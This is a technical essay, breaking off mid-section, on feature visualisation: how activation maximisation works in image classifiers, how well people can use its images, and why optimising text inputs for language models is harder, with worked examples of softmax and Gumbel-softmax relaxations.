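# Does feature visualisation transfer from image classifiers to large language models?

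## What is feature visualisation, and what does it assume?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks one part of a network, usually a single neuron, and generates an input that activates it as strongly as possible. If the network classifies photographs, this input is a picture, which the researcher examines to judge what the neuron detects. If repeated runs for the same neuron all produce curved lines, the neuron probably detects curves.

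Feature visualisation has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) open their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with this experiment. An experimenter has to try one picture after another on an animal, but knows every connection in an artificial network and so can calculate how to change a picture to increase the response. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this calculation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and named it activation maximisation. Image researchers spent the next decade refining it, but *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the same objective and update rule.

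### Neurons in an image classifier

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 154,587 numbers. The network turns these numbers into a classification in stages called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The last layer has one output for each class, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus".

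A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is its value on a given input. Most image networks are convolutional, which means they apply each set of weights at every position in the picture and get one number per position. The numbers from one set of weights make up a channel. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid of activations. All 169 activations in a channel measure the same pattern in different places, so in an image network "neuron" usually means a whole channel. Channel 151 of that layer responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, although the training data had no class for faces.

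The activations of a layer form a vector in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and researchers can maximise the activation along it just as they maximise the activation of a single neuron. For example, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, optimised an image for the sum, and got a black-and-white mosaic.

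### Neurons in a language model

Most large language models are transformers, and they receive text in a different form from the images a classifier receives. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored as that token's row in a table.

Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, so the vector at the word "bank" can include the information that a river was mentioned earlier in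 the sentence. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The neurons are in the feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its arithmetic, without the bias terms, roughly as follows, where x is the residual stream at one position:

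n = g(x W_in)

output = n W_out

The matrix W_in forms the weighted sums, and g is the non-linear function, typically a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU. Each entry of n is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron has its own row in W_out. The block multiplies each row by its neuron's activation and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream. A pattern in the input therefore activates a neuron, which then contributes a fixed vector scaled by its activation. One block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and its position in n, as *Emergent Specialization* (2025) does.

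The same weights apply at every position, so a text of twenty tokens gives twenty activations for one neuron, much as an image gives 169 for one channel. Attention allows each of the neuron's activations to depend on all the text up to that position.

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come straight out of the non-linear function g, not for the coordinates of the residual stream. The distinction makes sense because layers take in the residual stream and add to it through linear maps. Ignoring some detail about normalisation, one could rotate the stream's axes and adjust the surrounding weight matrices to match, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate meant something else. By contrast, g acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation just before it would change the output. This is some reason to think the axes of the feed-forward block are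 meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

### The objective, and one run

Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron on input x. Feature visualisation looks for

x* = argmax f(x),

which is the input at which f is largest. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights. Here the weights stay frozen and the input changes.

Erhan and colleagues also fixed the norm, or overall size, of the input, because without this limit a neuron's activation can have no maximum. For example, the activation of a first-layer neuron before the non-linear function is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the neuron's weights and b is a constant. Brightening an image for which w·x is positive raises this activation without limit. Among inputs of norm ρ, exactly one maximises it, x = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the neuron's weights. Deeper neurons have no such formula. Their activation is a complicated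 function of the pixels, possibly with many separate peaks, so the search has to proceed in steps.

Each step uses the gradient ∂f/∂x. This is a list with one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that training relies on, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The update is

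x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

with η a small step size. For a network trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, a run by Erhan and colleagues went like this:

1. Fill the 784 pixels with independent random values between 0 and 1. The picture looks like static.
2. Pass the picture through the network, note the neuron's activation, and compute the gradient.
3. Move every pixel a small step along the gradient.
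4. Rescale the picture so that its norm equals the average norm of the training images.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the activation no longer rises by much.

They did this from nine random starting pictures per neuron and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because there is no mathematical guarantee that this will happen. The patterns for some neurons in the third layer resembled digits. In networks trained on small patches of natural photographs, some looked like corners. The team also fed each finished pattern back into the network and found that, among the neurons in that layer, it mostly activated the one they had made it for.

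These networks and images were small, and when the patches grew from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, runs from different starts no longer settled on a single answer. Later work on full photographs takes more effort. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The plain method can also fail at this scale. Nguyen and colleagues started from noise and maximised a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a fine-grained pattern. Nearly all later work therefore adds regularisation, which pushes the image to look more like natural ones.

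### Searching a collection instead

A simpler way to find out what activates a neuron is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, often the top nine. These images are called dataset examples, and finding them requires no gradients.

The main argument for constructing an input is that real images contain too much. Nguyen and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. You can't tell from the photograph alone whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. In a constructed image, everything the optimiser added is there because it raised the activation. A collection of real images may also lack the most informative ones, and the top few can leave out part of what a neuron does. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose top nine training images all showed dog faces, although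 it also responded to flowers. The optimised images partly showed this. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that someone who searches a collection also has to decide how many examples to keep and work out what they have in common.

One advantage of dataset examples is their variety. Optimisation tends to return one extreme case, while a search of the dataset can find inputs that activate the neuron strongly, moderately or hardly at all. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a neuron whose optimised image, with its eyes and downward curves, misleadingly suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. When they ran the optimisation again and forced the results to differ from one another, the images pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon of similar colour and texture.

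*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses constructed images to establish a causal link between the image and the neuron's activation, and dataset examples to check how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of input also activates it. This division seems right. The two methods can also fail separately, because searching a dataset works on text exactly as it does on images, even if optimising an input does not.

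### Local and distributed representation

Whether the neuron is the right thing to explain depends on how the network stores its features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one neuron or across many. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local from distributed representations. In a local representation, each concept has its own neuron. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons represents each concept, and each neuron takes part in representing many concepts.

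The table codes four concepts both ways. A 1 means that the neuron is active.

| Concept | Local code (neurons 1, 2, 3, 4) | Distributed code (neurons 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Onion | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Bicycle | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 |

Both codes tell the four concepts apart. In the distributed code, the patterns for the two apes differ in only one neuron. Hinton and colleagues counted this similarity as a strength because what a network learns about chimpanzees partly carries over to gorillas. In feature visualisation, maximising neuron 2 in the local code should produce an image that looks like a gorilla. In the distributed code, neuron 2 is active for both apes and for bicycles, so the image may show any of these or a mixture, and nothing in it indicates that "gorilla" exists as a separate concept.

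The concept is still present in the distributed code, as a direction. Adding neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting neurons 3 and 4 gives 2 for the gorilla, 1 for the chimpanzee, 0 for the onion and −1 for the bicycle, so maximising this combination would favour gorillas. But someone has to know which combination to try, and a layer with thousands of neurons has infinitely many directions, compared with only one axis per neuron. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, concludes more generally that if information is distributed, researchers should study the vector of the whole layer and stop treating neurons as separate variables.

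The word "distributed" also covers codes in which each neuron has a clear meaning. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a code for coloured shapes in which one neuron stands for green, another stands for square, and a green square activates both. No single neuron stands for the green square, but feature visualisation would still work on each neuron. Problems arise with codes like the one in the table, where individual neurons mix unrelated things.

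### Three conditions

Feature visualisation explains a unit only if the input can be searched, the unit means something by itself, and a person can interpret the result. A unit is whatever the researcher has chosen to explain, such as a neuron or a direction.

Using a gradient to search for an input also requires that a small change to one valid input produce another. Erhan and colleagues noted that their technique applies to any network where we can compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the input. They could assume that a small step along the gradient would produce another image, because pixel values can change by small amounts. A language model has a gradient with respect to its token embeddings, but an embedding that has moved slightly will generally not match any row of the embedding table, so it won't correspond to a token.

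Feature visualisation needs a meaningful unit, but this is easy to overlook because the optimiser returns a result for any neuron, including one that represents nothing in particular. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) observed that inspecting single units "makes the implicit assumption" that they form an especially informative set of axes, and suggested that the information lies mostly in the space as a whole. The assumption has held up better in image classifiers than this suggests. Yosinski and colleagues expected distributed representations throughout their network but found detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces in its fourth and fifth layers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. The early evidence from large language models was less favourable. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022),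 Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that neurons in these models seem only rarely to match clean features. They proposed that this is because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

Feature visualisation assumes that people can interpret the optimised input. Erhan and colleagues stated that they were assuming inputs that "can be displayed and are meaningful for humans", and they tested only images. People can often interpret an image even when it is flawed. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues show an optimised picture with impossible geometry for a dog-head neuron, and the dog is still recognisable. The bell-pepper image shows that even pictures are not always enough. Text leaves less room for error, because a sequence of valid tokens can activate a neuron very strongly and still be gibberish. The researcher then knows what activates the neuron but has learned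 little about what it detects.

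## How well does it work in image classifiers?

Feature visualisation works in image classifiers, though not as well as its best-known pictures suggest. People can learn something true about a neuron from a constructed image, but in experiments, photographs from a dataset helped them at least as much. It also took researchers years to get readable images, and their solutions rely on facts about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

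### Why the plain method produces noise

The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its large shapes, while high-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry sharp edges, fine texture and noise. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert maximised neurons' activation without constraining the image, they got images full of high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in real life. Tuning the step size did not help. Running the optimisation for longer tended to bring out some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominated.

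They did not fully understand why these patterns form, but traced part of the cause to the layers that shrink an image in convolutional networks. Some of these layers move their window several pixels at a time (strided convolution), and others merge small blocks of values into one (pooling). During backpropagation through these layers, some pixels get larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. Each optimisation step adds a little of this pattern to the image.

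The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the noise appears less often in networks that resist adversarial examples.

### Making the picture readable

Many remedies change the objective from f(x) to

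f(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much this matters. Nobody has a formula for how natural an image looks, so researchers use substitutes.

The simplest substitute penalises high frequencies. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so static gets a large penalty and a clear sky gets a small one. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Edges also contain high frequencies, so these methods weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, is a slight improvement on blurring.

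Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly and at random before each step, then compute the gradient for the altered version. The search therefore favours images that keep activation high on average under such changes. A checkerboard that lines up exactly with a layer's stride may lose its effect when it moves by one pixel, but a dog's ear remains recognisable. At every step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

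The strength of the transformations can change the image that feature visualisation produces. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. For one unit, weak regularisation produced a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. Stronger transformations produced a cable-like structure, which also appeared in the unit's dataset examples. Without those examples, a researcher would have had little basis for choosing between the two images.

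A learned prior replaces hand-written rules with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This network is often a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image. The search varies z instead of the pixels and maximises f(G(z)), so it is limited to images that the generator can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but they are hard to use as evidence. If the image shows a dog on grass, the grass may have raised the activation, or the generator may have added it because dogs often stand on grass.

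The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to change the coordinates of the search. Pixel values in photographs are strongly correlated with those of their neighbours, but the coefficients of the Fourier waves are not, as long as the correlation between neighbours is the same all over the image. The program therefore stores the image as a list of coefficients z and computes the pixels from them:

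x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, w holds a scaling factor for each frequency, and ⊙ multiplies w and z entry by entry. The factors are larger for low frequencies, which carry most of the energy in photographs. Plain gradient ascent applies the scaling factor twice in each step, once when the gradient passes from x back to z and again when the program turns the new z into pixels. A frequency with a tenth of the scaling factor therefore moves a hundredth as far. High frequencies can still build up, but only if the gradient reinforces them step after step. The program also removes the correlation between the colour channels.

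This technique, called preconditioning, changes the path of the search but does not move the maxima. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to better maxima. It seemed to reduce the noise even without any other regularisation. Their standard method combines it with random transformations, and most of the experiments with human participants below tested that method.

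### Newer networks

The 2017 recipe worked on GoogLeNet and other networks of its time. Fel and colleagues found that it fails on modern ones, such as a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image, no matter how many transformations they applied. They averaged the frequencies in the vision transformer's visualisations over all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found much more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

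Their own method, MACO, describes each wave by its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests fall). People recognise objects mainly from phase, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and optimises only the phases. The team tested the resulting images on other classifiers. VGG16 recognised the intended class in 90% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe.

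They also found a trade-off between activation and naturalness. When they removed both the random crops and the added noise from MACO, the target output rose from about 5 to almost 12, but the images scored as less realistic on both of their measures.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimised images to match the activations of real images instead of maximising a neuron's activation. They observed that older methods often fill the picture with copies of one pattern, which produces many high activations in a channel. VITAL takes real image patches that activate the neuron strongly, records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed, and optimises an image until its own activations have a similar distribution. For neurons inside the network, it gives more weight to activations that matter to the target, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture for a beak neuron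 just because birds often stand on it. The images did better than those from earlier methods in the team's measurements and user study. However, they depend on a set of reference photographs, so gaps in the dataset limit VITAL much as they limit a dataset search.

### Several pictures for one neuron

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert corrected their reading of the dog-fur neuron by forcing several images to differ. They did this with a diversity term. The program optimises several images at once and measures how similar they are in style. For each image a, it computes a table G_a, known as a Gram matrix, from the activations in one layer. To fill in entry (i, j), it multiplies the activations of channels i and j at every position and adds up the products. The table records which patterns occur together, but not where. The program then maximises the neuron's activation on all the images together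 with

C = −Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images and each table counts as one long vector. The fraction is 1 for two images with the same mix of patterns and smaller for images with different mixes, so C rises as the images become less alike.

For one neuron in a late layer of GoogLeNet, this produced several kinds of ball. Pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details such as eyes. It also doesn't cleanly divide the images into categories a person would choose, such as footballs in one picture and golf balls in another.

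The diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars for a single neuron, unit 55 in layer mixed4e. Such a neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded from this that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

The three researchers found that random directions seem interpretable less often than neurons, but this is weak evidence because they gave no figures for either rate and picked the directions they displayed by hand. Two earlier studies had disagreed: *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that random directions were just as meaningful as neurons, while the later of the two found neurons interpretable more often. Neurons therefore looked like a better choice than random directions, though other directions might be better still. The researchers wrote that they had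 almost no idea how to select meaningful directions.

### Do the pictures help people?

For over a decade, researchers judged visualisations mostly by eye. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can use them to predict activations inside a network. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The references were either photographs or images made with the 2017 recipe. Some activated the channel strongly and others hardly at all. The participant then decided which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

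In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with constructed images and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

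Photographs have an advantage in this task because participants match them with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to help people understand how a network handles natural images. They also used test photographs with extreme activations to get the best possible performance, so people would probably do worse in ordinary use.

The main argument for constructed images is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. The experiment above did not test this directly, so Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test that did in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of the picture. The square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one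 copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. This should be easier for someone who knows that the unit responds to, say, a dog's eyes rather than its whole face.

The team recruited 323 people online and showed each person at most one kind of reference image. Constructed images helped, raising accuracy to 68% from 60% with no references. But photographs, a mixture of photographs and constructed images, and photographs blurred outside the most important patch all gave 66% to 67%, which was not significantly different from the result with constructed images alone. Simply choosing the copy whose main object is still visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the recruits, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. However, the squares were large, so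 understanding the cause precisely may not have improved people's scores.

The weakness may be partly due to the 2017 recipe. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 174 participants, using output units from three networks. People did significantly better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 recipe, and the 2017 images did not help significantly more than having no images. But no group saw photographs in place of the generated images, so we don't know whether MACO would have beaten a dataset search.

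Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the two-photograph test to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than constructed images for every network. Larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet. The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very highest. Accuracy fell almost to chance with constructed images and also fell sharply with photographs, so people could not learn much from either kind of image about how a unit behaves below its peak.

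The scores in these two-photograph tests are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, note that participants can use the weakly activating references to work out what a unit does not respond to, and then eliminate one of the answers. To test this, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Guessing would have scored 50%, but participants scored 60% for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer. The size of the error depends on the network, so it mainly affects comparisons between networks. It matters less when comparing photographs with constructed images on the same network, although elimination may be easier with photographs.

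### Does the network process them like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether a visualisation activates the same neurons as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They used the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. They fed each class's visualisation back into the network and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

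The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so a cat photograph was about as similar to the cat visualisation as to a pizza photograph in those layers. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a good visualisation leaves out the background and anything else the unit ignores, so its activations should differ somewhat from a photograph's. The team accepts that low-level features could differ, but they expected a resemblance in the layers that respond to complex patterns and parts of objects. In many middle layers they found hardly any. They tested only the 2017 method, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new one run the same check. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it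 so that its visualisations show arbitrary images, while barely changing how it processes photographs.

The team also proved a limit on what a visualisation could reveal even if the optimiser worked perfectly. Suppose a researcher knows which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, and wants to predict the activation for a new input. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron there is another possible function with the same highest and lowest points that would make the prediction wrong by at least half the range. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

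Knowing a function's minimum and maximum, and where they occur, does not tell you which function it is. For example, on the numbers from 0 to 1, the functions x and x²⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first equals 0.9 and the second only about 0.12. The extremes can be enough under very strong assumptions, such as that the activation depends on a single number and its graph is a straight line, but these do not describe an image classifier.

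The theorem is about guarantees, and real networks may be more predictable than the worst case, since people in the experiments did better than chance with constructed images. The theorem's reasoning also counts against relying on a few top dataset examples, because they too leave most of the function unknown.

### Typical images instead of extreme ones

Recent work has moved away from the single most activating image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this image is a poor representative even with regularisation. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)), and in many dimensions the peak can look nothing like a typical sample. For example, if every pixel value were drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image would be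 plain grey, but almost every draw would look like static.

They look for a distribution of images instead. Among all distributions with a high enough average activation, they choose the one closest to natural images, which is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)).

Here p is the distribution of natural images, and β is larger when the required activation is higher. Strongly activating images get more weight, but images that are very improbable under p remain rare unless their activation is high enough to compensate. In practice, a diffusion model approximates p, and the gradient of the activation steers the model as it removes noise.

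Zhou and colleagues tested the new method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The study was small and measured whether the images seemed clear, not whether people understood the feature correctly. The diffusion model is also a learned prior, so, as with other learned priors, it is hard to separate its contribution from that of the network under study. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

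Images that seem clear can still mislead. Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers with 377 participants. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. Participants saw a MACO image and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature appeared. Some then tried to point to the feature in a new photograph, and others described it in words. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest score on the pointing task.

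The study also suggests that interpretability has not improved along with vision models. On the pointing task, where chance is 50, a classifier trained on labelled images scored 86, while four general-purpose models, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, scored between 71 and 80. All participants saw both kinds of image, so the study can't show how much the constructed images contributed.

### A source of hypotheses

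Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who defend feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding without other tools. On this view, a constructed image suggests what a neuron might detect, and the researcher then tests the idea in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend the method for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Fel and colleagues add that it can help counter confirmation bias.

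*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) pairs constructed images with dataset examples, as *Zoom In* did. It takes the examples from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, because the few examples with the highest activations can be misleading on their own.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried feature visualisation where the right answers were largely known. TRIBE v2 predicts human brain activity from the activations of a video model. Bladon and Bent constructed images to maximise the predicted activity in seven visual regions, with five runs for each. The images for V1, which responds to edges, contained many small edges. The images for a region that responds to faces had eyes, noses and mouths, and the best one produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of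 a face. The images for a motion region contained streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph, although every input was a still picture.

Someone who knew nothing about these three regions could have formed roughly the right hypothesis from the images. The method did less well for a region that responds to scenes and buildings. All five runs produced parallel lines, and a newcomer would more likely have guessed that the region detects stripes.

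## Why can text not be optimised in the way an image is?

Feature visualisation methods for images all change the picture in small steps. A pixel can go from green to red through many intermediate colours, and the picture is a valid input at every stage. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that language has no such path, because nothing between the word "green" and the word "red" makes sense. Each position in a text holds one token or another, so a small step along the gradient does not lead to a new text.

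Trying every possible text isn't practical either. BERT, the language model in their experiments, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so testing each one at a single position takes 30,522 runs of the model. That is manageable, but there are about 2.6 × 10²² texts of five tokens. Researchers therefore use the gradient to optimise a continuous substitute for the text, then convert the result into tokens, and this conversion causes much of the trouble.

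### Optimising the embeddings

Embeddings are already continuous, so the simplest approach is to optimise them directly. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, write a text of T tokens as a list of embeddings E = [e₁, …, e_T] and look for

argmax_E f(E),

where f(E) is the neuron's activation. They then replace each optimised vector with the nearest embedding of a real word.

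Nothing keeps the vectors close to real words during the search. Poerner and colleagues found that their optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) later got 0.124 for neurons in BERT. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.67 in BERT.

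The nearest words can also be misleading when they are close. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, optimised a sequence of vectors to make the language model GPT-2 perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also pulled the vectors towards an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. They tried 62 of these texts on each of five tasks. On four of the tasks, the words nearest to the vectors overlapped with the unrelated text by 94% or more on average, yet accuracy fell by 2% or less. A person reading those words would have been wrong about what the vectors did. They created these cases on purpose, so ordinary optimisation may not produce such extreme ones, but the results show that a vector can lie next to a word without having the same effect on the model.

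### Optimising a mixture of words

Another way to represent a token is as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the embedding table M picks out that word's row. If the rows of X are the one-hot vectors for a whole text, then E = XM. Poerner and colleagues let the entries of X take any value, and the search becomes

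argmax_X f(XM).

Each position now holds a mixture of word embeddings. But the entries of X can become very large or negative, and the model was never trained on such inputs.

The softmax function rules out these values. It turns any list of numbers x into positive weights that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

The optimiser still changes X, but the model receives PM, where each row of P is the softmax of the same row of X:

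argmax_X f(PM).

The weights may still be spread over many words, which is also unlike anything in training. Gumbel-softmax deals with this by gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed it as a general way to compute gradients through a random choice. The search becomes

argmax_X f(P^gbl M), with each row p^gbl = softmax((log p + g) / τ).

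Here g contains one random number for each word, g_i = −log(−log u_i), where u_i is uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, word i has the largest entry in log p + g with probability exactly p_i. Each step therefore amounts to drawing a word at random according to the weights p.

As the temperature τ approaches 0, p^gbl approaches a one-hot vector, and as τ grows, the weights approach equal values. Jang and colleagues find that lowering the temperature brings the samples closer to one-hot but makes the gradient vary more from one draw to the next, while raising it steadies the gradient but blends the samples. They therefore start at a high temperature and lower it gradually, which is known as annealing. At the end of the search, the researcher reads off the word with the largest weight at each position.

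### A run with three words

Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "hat", the text is one word long, and the three words have weights a, b and c. Let the neuron's activation be

f = a + 1.2b + 2c + 8ab.

The activation is 1 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and 2 for "hat", so "hat" is the right answer because it has the highest activation. The term 8ab stands for the non-linearity of a real network. It is zero for any single word but large for a blend of "cat" and "dog".

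If the weights can take any value, the search never ends. For example, a = b = 10 and c = 0 gives an activation of 822.

Suppose the search uses softmax and starts from equal weights of one third, where the activation is 2.29. The gradient with respect to the three entries of x is 0.16 for "cat", 0.23 for "dog" and −0.39 for "hat". The first step therefore lowers the weight of "hat", even though "hat" is the word with the highest activation. This happens because the gradient measures the effect of adding a little more "hat" to the blend, not the effect of replacing the blend with "hat". The search ends at about 49% "cat" and 51% "dog", with an activation of 3.10, which is higher than any real word can reach. Choosing the word with the largest weight gives "dog", and the activation drops to 1.2.

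Lowering the temperature in Gumbel-softmax reduces the advantage of the blend. The table shows one draw at three temperatures, with weights p of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and noise g of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Temperature τ | "cat" | "dog" | "hat" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 2.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.96 |

At a temperature of 0.1, each sample is almost a real word, so drawing "hat" gives an activation close to that of the real word. Averaged over many draws, the gradient now raises the weight of "hat". But this may happen too late. While the temperature is high, every sample is a blend, and the gradient keeps lowering the weight of "hat", as it did with plain softmax. If that weight has fallen to one in a thousand by the time the samples resemble real words, only about one draw in a thousand will be "hat", and the search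 will probably settle on "cat" or "dog".

The difficulty comes entirely from the term 8ab. Without it, the activation would be a weighted average of the three words' activations, so no blend could have a higher activation than the best single word.

### A small model trained on captions

Poerner and colleagues tested all four methods on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. It contains two GRUs, an older type of network that updates a vector after processing each word. One GRU predicts the next word, and the other predicts a numerical description of the captioned picture. They picked 160 neurons at random from the projection layer, which produces these predictions, and looked for the five-word text that activated each one most. For comparison, they also searched a corpus of captions for the five-word sequence that activated each neuron most.

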